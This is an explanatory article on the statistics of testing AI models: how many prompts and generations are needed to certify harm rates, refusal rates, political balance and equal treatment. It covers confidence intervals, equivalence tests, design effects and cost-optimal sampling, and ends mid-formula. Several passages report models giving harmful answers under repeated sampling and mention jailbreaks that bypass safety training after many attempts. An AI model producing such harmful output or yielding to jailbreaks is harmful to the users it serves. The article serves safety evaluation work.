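# How many samples it takes to certify how an AI model behaves across a population

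## What is sampled and what a sample can show

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a written request, or prompt. Developers and outside researchers test these models by sending them sets of prompts and scoring the responses, often with a second language model, called the judge. Some questions they want to answer are about single responses, such as whether a piece of code runs. Many others are about the responses taken together, such as whether a model is politically balanced. A single left-leaning or even-handed answer does not settle that question. Nobody can read every answer a model gives, so testers read a sample and infer what the rest are like.

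A developer might claim that a chatbot is politically balanced, meaning that its answers to political questions lean left as often as they lean right. The developer might also claim that the chatbot treats demographic groups equally, for instance by refusing requests at the same rate whichever group the user belongs to, and that it gives a harmful answer less than once in 10,000 requests. All three claims are about rates, and the statistics of estimating a rate from a sample are old and well understood. But the claims require samples of very different sizes. About a thousand independent answers give a usable first estimate of political lean, while checking the harm claim takes tens of thousands.

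### The population and the behaviour rate

The population is the full set of requests and responses that a claim is about. For the harm claim, it might be every request that reaches the chatbot in a year, together with every response. A developer who limits the claim to requests in English, for example, has chosen a different population and probably a different rate. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users. An English-only test would miss the main language of most of its users.

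A generation is one response sampled from the model to one prompt. The behaviour rate is the share of generations in the population that show the behaviour being tested. If a chatbot refuses in 40 of 1,000 sampled generations, the sample rate is 4%, which the tester uses as an estimate of the population rate.

It is easy to make the mistake of counting prompts instead of the responses users receive. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of the model card (a developer's published description of a model) for Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so the rate per response cannot be calculated from the published figures.

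### Two layers of chance

Suppose a tester writes 500 political questions and puts each to the chatbot once. A colleague who wrote another 500 would get a somewhat different result. The tester would also get a somewhat different result by sending the original 500 again, because the model generates its answers partly at random. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how far the picks can stray from the most probable token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together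 changes the order in which it adds up numbers, and therefore how it rounds them, which can change the token the model picks.

Safety verdicts also vary in this way. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got a verdict of refusal on some runs and of partial or full compliance on others. With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and only the seed changing, 12% to 24% still did. Verdicts on requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Some of the changes came from the judge rather than the model.

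Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 openly harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When they sampled one response per request at temperature 0, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1.0, 74.0% drew at least one. Because one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count, the 74.0% is not the rate at which the model gives harmful answers, but it shows how little a single response reveals about a prompt. Broadwater notes in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) that safety benchmarks typically collect only one response per prompt. In Broadwater's repeated runs, about 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0.

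Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two layers by treating the test questions as draws from a much larger, unseen set. The score on question i is then

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average score the model would get on that question over endless repeats, and ε_i is the luck of the particular response. For a behaviour that either occurs or does not, x_i is the elicitation probability: the probability that one generation to that prompt shows the behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.3 looks harmless in seven single tries out of ten. The behaviour rate is the average of these probabilities over all the requests in the population.

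### Error bars and wrong verdicts

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate when the tester repeats the whole exercise. For n independent observations of a behaviour with rate p,

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If 100 answers lean left or right and 50 of them lean left, the standard error of the left-leaning share is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, warns that a gap of 2 points between two models on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise. For example, if two models each get about 70% of 2,000 questions right, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

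A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. In the example of 100 answers, that is 40.2% to 59.8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that under repeated sampling 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate, and that people commonly misread this as a 95% probability that the one interval they calculated contains it. An interval that includes 50% does not certify that the model is balanced. This one is also compatible with a model that leans left 58% of the time. Ruling that out requires an equivalence test, which can establish that a difference is smaller than a stated margin.

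The tolerance is the largest behaviour rate or group difference that a claim about a model allows. Certifying the model means rejecting, at a stated error rate, the hypothesis that it exceeds the tolerance. A false positive is certifying a model that exceeds the tolerance, and a false negative is failing to certify one that is within it. Power is the probability that a test reaches its intended verdict when that verdict is true. For certification, this is the probability that a model within the tolerance passes.

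Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the tester certifies a model only if none of 299 independent generations is harmful. A model with a true harm rate of 1% passes with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, so the false-positive rate is just under 5%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, which gives the test 74% power and a 26% false-negative rate against that model. A model with a true rate of 0.9% is also within the tolerance, but it passes less than 7% of the time. A power figure therefore means little unless the assumed true rate is stated with it.

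Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than putting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, has only 22.6% power to distinguish a model with a 0.5% harm rate from one with a 1% rate. Raising the power to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

### The basic sample-size formula

Planning reverses the calculation. The tester decides how wide an error to accept and solves for the sample. Write E for the margin of error, the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval:

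E = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The true p is unknown before the test, but p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so planning with 0.5 ensures that the sample is large enough. This is also the natural value for the balance claim. If E is 3 percentage points, n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,067 independent observations.

Halving the margin of error takes a sample four times as large, because sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. The figures below are rounded to the nearest whole observation.

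| Margin of error (95%) | Rate near 50% | Rate near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 384 | 138 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 384 |
| ±1.5 points | 4,268 | 1,537 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,457 |

Ten generations for each of 107 prompts also make 1,070 observations, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the sample is worth fewer than 1,070 independent observations. The factor by which it falls short is called the design effect.

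### Where the formula fails

The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal curve, and the formula assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow that curve. They nearly do when the sample contains many responses with the behaviour and many without it, but not when it contains only a handful of either. One harmful response in 100 gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point and an interval from −0.95% to 2.95%, which includes impossible negative rates. No harmful responses in 100 gives an estimated standard error of zero and an interval containing only 0%, even though 100 responses cannot prove that the model never misbehaves.

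Bowyer and colleagues describe both faults and, in simulations, found one that is harder to spot: with samples of 100, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For small samples they recommend other methods, including the Wilson score interval, which for one event in 100 runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. They find the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, wider than necessary. For a safety claim that is probably the better way to err, since the extra width leads the tester to withhold a certificate more often than to grant one wrongly. Kaur calculates that with no failures in 520 prompts, the Clopper-Pearson interval still includes rates of up to 0.57%.

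The harm claim is one of these cases. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 requests, a sample of 10,000 independent generations will contain one on average, but 36.8% of such samples will contain none, and the textbook interval will then have zero width. A margin of 3 percentage points is also too wide to be useful, because it is 300 times the rate in the claim.

### Thousands of test prompts, billions of requests

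The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the population. A random sample of 1,067 answers gives practically the same margin for a service that produces a million answers as for one that produces a trillion, so a modest test can usefully measure political lean across an enormous service. The same test can miss a rare harm that still occurs a great many times across the service.

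The eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed hold between 250 and 2,100 prompts. By comparison, ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, roughly 29,000 a second, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on the study *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). Use has grown since, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports more than one billion active users for the company's models. If one in 10,000 answers to 2.5 billion daily messages were harmful, users would receive 250,000 harmful answers a day. Angell and colleagues note that even a model with one harmful output per million queries would average one a day on a service that receives a million queries a day.

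By Kaur's figures, a model with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 94.9% chance of producing no failures on 520 independent prompts and an 81.1% chance on 2,100. A model with ten times that rate, one in 1,000, still has a 59.4% chance of producing no failures on 520 prompts. To bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5% when the rate is one in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 independent trials.

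Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day. It gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) adds that deployed models receive more varied inputs than testers give them. Adding more test prompts of the same kind does not cover that variety.

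### Prompts, generations and subgroups

A planner has to choose the number of prompts, the number of generations per prompt, and the number of samples in each subgroup.

Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests. In the first, one prompt in 10,000 always draws a harmful answer and the others never do, so a tester learns nothing from repeating prompts and needs new ones. In the second, every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, so a repeat is just as informative as a new prompt. Real models fall somewhere in between. In Miller's split of the score, repeats average out the randomness in the responses, ε, but not the differences between prompts, so beyond some point only more prompts will reduce the error.

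The number of samples per subgroup limits what a tester can conclude about equal treatment. If a tester spreads 1,067 independent observations evenly over ten demographic groups, each group gets about 107. For rates near 50%, the margin of error is then 9.5 points within a group, compared with 3 for the whole sample, and 13.4 points for the difference between two groups. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes 10,670 observations in total for the rate within every group, and about 21,340 for the difference between any two groups.

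## Writing the claim so that a test can refute it

"This chatbot treats men and women equally" is too vague to test. Before sampling, the tester has to decide which quantity should be equal, over which population, within what tolerance, and how often the test may wrongly certify a model. A testable version might be that, across the English-language health questions users send the chatbot this year, the share of answers that advise seeing a doctor differs by less than 5 percentage points between women and men. The test would have at most a 5% chance of certifying a model whose difference is 5 points or more.

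Regulations rarely supply such numbers. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) found that none of the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Aviation standards do set one, allowing a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first fix an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Testers would then compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. Anyone could repeat the test using the same published probability and input range, and either confirm or refute the certificate.

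### Four kinds of quantity

The simplest quantity is an average rate, such as the share of all answers that are harmful. An average can hide a much higher rate among a minority of users. If 95% of users get harmful answers 0.5% of the time and the other 5% get them 10.5% of the time, the overall rate is 1%.

To test a claim that a model treats two groups equally, the tester has to specify whether to subtract the groups' rates or divide them. Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of one group's requests and 2% of another's. The difference is 2 percentage points whether the tester counts refusals or answers, but the ratio is 2 for refusals and 0.98 for answers. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) shows how this choice affects the sample size needed for medical models, counting a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as fair. In the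 paper's main scenario, the model detects 75% of cases in both groups. Showing that the detection rates are equivalent takes 1,230 patients, while showing the same for the miss rates takes 11,067, even though the miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate.

The sign of a difference matters too. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse requests that would shift power, computes both a signed and an unsigned bias for each model. The average signed bias across models can be zero even if every model is biased, because biases in opposite directions cancel.

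Other claims concern the shape of a distribution, usually how the elicitation probability varies from prompt to prompt. Models can have the same average rate but differ in this spread, like the two imagined chatbots that each gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests. A tester who takes one generation per prompt cannot tell such models apart. NIST's *New Report*, an article from February 2026, gives a real example from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements are valid. The models were more consistent on individual table problems than on individual logic problems, but their results varied more from one table problem to another.

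Finally, a claim can concern the worst prompt or subgroup. No sample can show that the worst prompt in a huge population is harmless, because the sample probably does not include it. A weaker claim is testable, such as that at most 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability above 10%. An average does not show how bad the worst case is. Levy and Perl's method estimates a failure probability around each sampled input and then usually averages the results within a category, so a category can score well even if it contains some very unreliable inputs.

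A tester can examine every subgroup on a short list, but the gap between the highest and lowest results will exaggerate the true differences. *PowerBench* compares eight languages by the gap between their highest and lowest refusal rates. If the true refusal rate were 50% in all eight, and a tester sent 100 separate prompts in each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points on average. *PowerBench* allows for this by shuffling the data 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one.

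### Which hypothesis to reject

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data would be surprising were it true. If the data are not surprising, the null hypothesis stands, although nobody has shown it to be true. It therefore gets the benefit of the doubt, and a tester who wants to certify a model should not give that benefit to the model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up certification this way:

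H₀: R ≥ τ  against  H₁: R < τ

where R is the model's true failure rate and τ is the tolerance. Rejecting H₀ certifies the model. The usual limit on the false-positive rate is 5%, though a tester may derive a stricter one from the loss that a wrong certificate would cause.

If the tester reversed the two hypotheses and presumed that the model's harm rate was within a tolerance of 1%, 20 harmless generations would not contradict this, so the model would pass. But a model with a 10% harm rate produces 20 harmless generations 12% of the time, and a model with a 1% rate does so 82% of the time. Under the reversed test, a developer could improve a bad model's chances of passing by testing it less. When the tester instead presumes that the harm rate exceeds 1%, 20 generations are too few to certify any model.

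### Why "no significant difference" certifies nothing

The standard test for comparing two groups takes "there is no difference" as its null hypothesis, which makes it suitable for detecting bias and unsuitable for certifying its absence. Suppose a tester sends the chatbot 50 health questions from women and 50 others from men, and it advises seeing a doctor in 60% of the first set and 50% of the second. The standard error of the difference is

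√( 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 ) = 9.9 percentage points

and the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +29 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant. It also includes a difference of 29 points, which nobody would call equal treatment. If the true rates really were 60% and 50%, a test of this size would miss the difference about 83% of the time.

Researchers make this mistake often. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the authors claimed equivalence after a test for a difference was non-significant. It is easy to make the same mistake with results on language models. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant type on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Of 720 comparisons, five were significant, and two remained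 so after a correction for the number of tests. Personas may hardly affect the scores, or the tests may have had too little power to detect the effects, and the count of significant results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials. In a sample that large, even an effect far too small to matter is statistically significant. A tester who required "no significant difference" would pass nearly every model when the sample was too small and fail nearly all of them once it was large enough.

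### The equivalence test

An equivalence test takes "the difference is at least as large as the margin" as the hypothesis to reject. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the most common procedure, known as two one-sided tests, or TOST. Write d for the true difference between the groups and Δ for the margin, which here is the tolerance. The tester has to reject two null hypotheses:

d ≤ −Δ  and  d ≥ Δ

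With an observed difference D and its standard error SE, the model passes at a 5% error rate if

(D + Δ) / SE ≥ 1.645  and  (D − Δ) / SE ≤ −1.645

This is the same as requiring the 90% interval, D ± 1.645 × SE, to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. Each test can have the full 5% error rate because the true difference cannot lie beyond both margins at once, so at most one of the rejections can be wrong.

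In the example with 50 questions a side, the 90% interval runs from about −6 to +26 points, so the model fails a 5-point test. It would have failed even if both observed rates had been 50%, because the interval would have extended 16 points in each direction. Near a rate of 50%, passing a 5-point test requires at least 542 independent observations a side.

A reasonable chance of passing takes many more. The usual planning formula for each side is

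n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (Δ − |d|)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates, d is the difference the tester assumes to be true, α is the error rate and β is the chance of failing a model with that difference. The z values come from the normal curve: 1.645 for an α of 5%, and 1.282 for a β of 20%, which means 80% power. The formula halves β because a model with no true difference can fail at either margin. For rates near 50%, a margin of 5 points and a true difference of zero,

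n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,713

independent observations a side. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with the same power, in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 1,570. Certifying equality therefore costs about 9% more than detecting a difference as large as the margin, provided the groups really are equal.

If they are not quite equal, the required number of samples rises steeply, because the test has to separate the true difference from the margin. The formula then somewhat overstates that number. It halves β to allow for failure at either margin, but a model with a true difference of 2 points is in practice only at risk of failing at the nearer one. Lakens notes that a non-zero difference calls for an iterative calculation. The last column below gives its result, with 80% power and a 5-point margin throughout.

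| True difference | Observations a side, by the formula | By iterative calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,713 | 1,713 |
| 1 point | 2,677 | 2,019 |
| 2 points | 4,758 | 3,435 |
| 3 points | 10,705 | 7,729 |
| 4 points | 42,820 | 30,913 |

Choosing a sample size by assuming a true difference of exactly zero is risky. With 1,713 observations a side, a model with a true difference of 2 points passes only about 54% of the time, even though it is well within the tolerance.

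Published formulas also differ in the error rate they assume. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the 95% interval to lie within the margins, which allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding equivalence. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* also gives the formula with α/2 in place of α. For the 5-point example, this stricter convention raises the sample from 1,713 to 2,102 a side.

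The European Medicines Agency also warns that poor measurement makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which is a problem for any equivalence test. If a judge recognises 80% of the answers that advise seeing a doctor and wrongly flags 20% of the others, a true difference of 7 points between the groups will appear as 4.2. With a large enough sample, the model will then pass a 5-point test that it should fail. Poor scoring also tends to hide bias in an ordinary test for a difference, but finding no difference in that test does not certify the model.

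*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used the procedure on language models. Annotators rated 250 pairs of answers on a scale where 3.0 meant equal quality, and an ordinary test found no significant departure from 3.0 in any of eight comparisons. Because a nonsignificant result is not evidence of equality, the paper also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30, set beforehand, and all eight comparisons passed.

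### Setting the margin

Equivalence means only that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, so a wider margin makes the claim weaker. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports equivalent scores in the two languages for 12 models, using a margin of ±10 points. For four of those models, paired tests also found a significant difference, of up to 4.8 points. The two results are consistent because the differences, though real, are smaller than the margin. But the equivalence result offers little reassurance to a user who cares about a 5-point gap.

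A margin stated as a ratio can look stricter than it is. Watson and colleagues describe a model that finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another. The ratio is 0.80, the lower limit of their fair range, even though the model misses 19 more cancers per hundred in the second group. They suggest starting from the number of extra missed cases that would be acceptable. If that is five per hundred, the ratio has to be at least 90/95, or about 0.95.

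Lakens and the European Medicines Agency disagree about what to do when the sample is too small for the desired margin. Lakens, writing for psychologists who often have no theory of how small an effect must be to be negligible, proposes setting the margin at the smallest effect the study has enough power to examine. The agency calls it bad practice to define an arbitrary margin because it is achievable, and wants the applicant to admit that the trial cannot show equivalence. The agency's rule is better for certifying a model, because under Lakens's rule a developer could widen the margin by collecting less data.

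Deriving the margin from other models has a similar weakness. *Relative Bias* (2025) sets it to a multiple of the standard deviation of the baseline models' average bias scores. A test with this margin can show that a model is no more unusual than the baseline models. But the margin widens when their average scores are further apart, and if they all share a bias, a model with the same bias passes.

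*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin that its data support rather than choosing one. For the 50 questions a side, that would be about 26 points. This is a fair summary of the evidence, and readers can compare it with their own tolerance, but it is a certificate only if someone set that tolerance without looking at the result.

### A fixed benchmark or a wider universe of questions

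The tester also has to say whether the prompts in the test are the whole population or a sample from a larger one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to a refusal rate or a harm rate. According to *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024), benchmarking aims to determine how well a model should perform on tasks similar to those in the benchmark, which is generalized accuracy.

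The same average can serve as the estimate of either one, but the error bars differ. For a fixed benchmark, the only chance involved is in the model's responses. For the wider universe, there is also chance in which questions the benchmark happens to contain. With n prompts and K generations per prompt,

SE (fixed benchmark) = √( W / (nK) )

SE (wider universe) = √( (B + W/K) / n )

where B is the variance of the elicitation probabilities between prompts and W is the average variance of single responses to the same prompt. Miller works out a case in which the elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For 500 prompts, the 95% margins of error are then:

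| Generations per prompt | These 500 prompts only | All similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | ±1.1 points | ±2.8 points |
| 100 | ±0.4 points | ±2.6 points |

Adding generations shrinks the first margin towards zero, but the second never falls below 2.5 points. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) focuses on adding generations because a benchmark's set of prompts is typically fixed. That is a sensible way to measure the benchmark score precisely, but a developer who attached the ±0.4 to a claim about all similar requests would understate the error by a factor of more than six.

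The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can also determine whether a gap between two models counts as significant. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and NIST notes that some pairs may differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed benchmark but not in generalized accuracy, which covers a wider universe of questions. The simple standard error, which treats each question's score as one observation, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. This method gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

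A fixed benchmark is the right population for a claim about a fixed list, such as the claim that a model refuses at least 99% of the 300 requests on a regulator's list. For a claim about how a model treats its users, the benchmark has to be treated as a sample from a larger set of questions. This makes the error bars wider, and they still cover only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

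## Dividing the budget between prompts and generations

A tester with a budget of 10,000 generations could send 10,000 prompts once each, or 100 prompts 100 times each. The first plan gives a much more precise estimate of the behaviour rate across all similar requests.

### The variance of an average

Suppose the tester draws n prompts at random and generates K responses to each. In Miller's split of the score, the average score on one prompt is its elicitation probability plus the average of K pieces of luck. Averaging K independent pieces of luck divides their variance by K. The variance of one prompt's average is therefore B + W/K, with B and W again the between-prompt and within-prompt variances. Averaging over n independent prompts divides everything by n:

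variance = B/n + W/(nK)

In Miller's example of evenly spread elicitation probabilities, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The two add up to 1/4, which is also what p(1 − p) gives for an overall rate of 50%. The standard errors of the two plans are then

10,000 prompts, once each: √( (1/12)/10,000 + (1/6)/10,000 ) = 0.5 points

100 prompts, 100 times each: √( (1/12)/100 + (1/6)/10,000 ) = 2.9 points

With the total number of generations fixed, the second term is the same however the tester divides them, so the best plan uses the most prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule assuming that new prompts are available and cost nothing extra. *CyclicJudge* (2026) adds that once the tester has used every prompt in the set, any remaining budget should go to more generations per prompt. Measured variances usually support using more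 prompts. On the exam benchmark MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to the choice of questions and much of the rest to wording and other design choices.

### Design effect and effective sample size

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two generations to the same prompt are than two generations to different prompts. It equals the between-prompt share of the total variance:

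ρ = B / (B + W)

In Miller's example it is (1/12)/(1/4), or 1/3. Substituting ρ into the variance formula gives

variance = (B + W)/(nK) × [ 1 + (K − 1)ρ ]

The first factor is the variance that nK independent observations would have. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians write as 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of size m. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. For 100 prompts with 100 generations each, the design effect is 1 + 99/3 = 34 and the effective sample size is 10,000/34, or 294. The standard error is √(0.25/294), which is again 2.9 points.

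| Prompts × generations | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 5,000 × 2 | 1.33 | 7,500 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 × 10 | 4 | 2,500 | 1.0 points |
| 100 × 100 | 34 | 294 | 2.9 points |

With the same correlation, ten generations for each of 107 prompts give about as much information as 268 independent observations. The margin of error is then 6 points, twice what it would be with 1,070 independent observations.

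Real correlations can be higher or lower than 1/3. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models with search tools up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. The correlation ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions of the benchmark GAIA, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on the easiest. With ten generations per question, these give design effects of 3.7 and 8.0. They recommend adding questions rather than repeats. Their illustration assumes that the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, higher than any they measured. Spreading 400 runs over 100 questions instead of 10 reduces the standard error by 68% in that illustration, and would still reduce it by 61% at a correlation of 0.30.

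A common mistake is to calculate the standard error as if all nK responses were independent. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that does this, although their own variance decomposition contradicts it. For 100 prompts with 100 generations each, the formula would give 0.5 points instead of 2.9. To correct this, Miller proposes averaging the K scores for each prompt, then calculating the standard error from the n averages. Alternatively, Chandrahas's software offers a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole prompts with all their generations.

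Prompts can also resemble each other. Miller measured this with Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so the 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The threefold increase on DROP comes from different questions about the same passage, although Chandrahas describes it as the effect of sampling the same item repeatedly.

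Safety prompts often have this structure, because writers produce many variants from a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. If a tester writes ten paraphrases of each of 100 requests and generates five responses to each paraphrase, only the 100 requests are independent, so the tester should average over the 50 responses to each request before calculating the standard error.

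### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports four harmful cases on 328 prompts but leaves the unit of analysis unclear. Gizmodo reported this as a harmful response in four of more than 300 cases. On that reading, four prompts drew a harmful response, and Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But users receive responses, and the card gives no count of harmful responses.

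If one harmful response out of five was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all 1,640. Putting error bars on the rate would require both the exact number and the correlation between responses to the same prompt. According to the card, the model was disrupted in about half of its responses in one of the four cases. That prompt's elicitation probability was evidently far above the average, which is a sign of such correlation. If the correlation were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the 1,640 responses would be worth about 547 independent ones.

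Kaur recommends stating the unit and either the correlation or the effective sample size. In nine public disclosures on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with enough information to judge how strongly the responses were correlated. Correlation is also a problem when human experts attack a model. If an expert sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. An independent repetition requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

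### When a new prompt costs more than a generation

One generation per prompt is best only if new prompts are free. Someone may have to write each prompt, check it and decide what would count as a harmful answer, while another generation costs a fraction of a cent to a few cents. Write c_p for the cost of a prompt and c_g for the cost of generating and scoring one response. The total cost is

n × (c_p + K × c_g)

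For a given budget, the best K is the one with the smallest product of cost and variance. Leaving out n, which cancels, the product is

(B + W/K) × (c_p + K × c_g) = B × c_p + W × c_g + K × B × c_g + W × c_p / K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

K = √( (c_p / c_g) × (W / B) )

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many households to interview in each village. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, write the second ratio as (1 − ρ)/ρ, which equals W/B.

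Suppose a prompt costs $2, a scored generation costs 1 cent, and the variances are those of Miller's example, so that W/B is 2. Then K = √(200 × 2) = 20. A budget of $2,200 buys:

| Generations per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,094 | 1.51 points |
| 10 | 1,047 | 0.98 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.96 points |
| 40 | 916 | 0.98 points |
| 100 | 733 | 1.08 points |

Going from one generation per prompt to ten reduces the error by about a third, but anything between 10 and 40 is nearly as good as 20. If the prompts come from a log of real requests and each costs no more than a generation, the formula gives K = 1.4, and one or two generations per prompt are equally efficient.

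Efficiency also changes little near the optimum in surveys and medical trials. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, examined a survey of 15 households per village in Laos. With a correlation of 0.05, the best number in urban areas would have been nine, but the actual design was still 94% as efficient as the optimum. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* considers a medical study in which recruiting a patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. For the same statistical power, the study costs 12,180 units with one measurement per patient, 9,120 with two and 8,400 with four, the cheapest design.

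Pettersson and Sisouphanthong give several reasons to treat the calculated optimum as rough. The costs and correlations are uncertain, and each quantity a survey measures has its own correlation and so its own best group size. A test that measures both refusals and political lean would need a compromise between the best group sizes for each.

### Sampling by stratum

A tester who knows something about the population in advance can divide it into strata, such as topics or languages, and sample each one separately. Suppose 90% of requests are ordinary and the chatbot refuses 1% of them, while 10% are borderline and it refuses 40%. The overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. In a simple random sample, the number of borderline requests varies by chance, and the estimate varies with it. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size removes that part of the error.

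Neyman allocation goes further and takes more from the strata where responses vary more. The number of observations in stratum h is

n_h = n × N_h × S_h / Σ( N_i × S_i )

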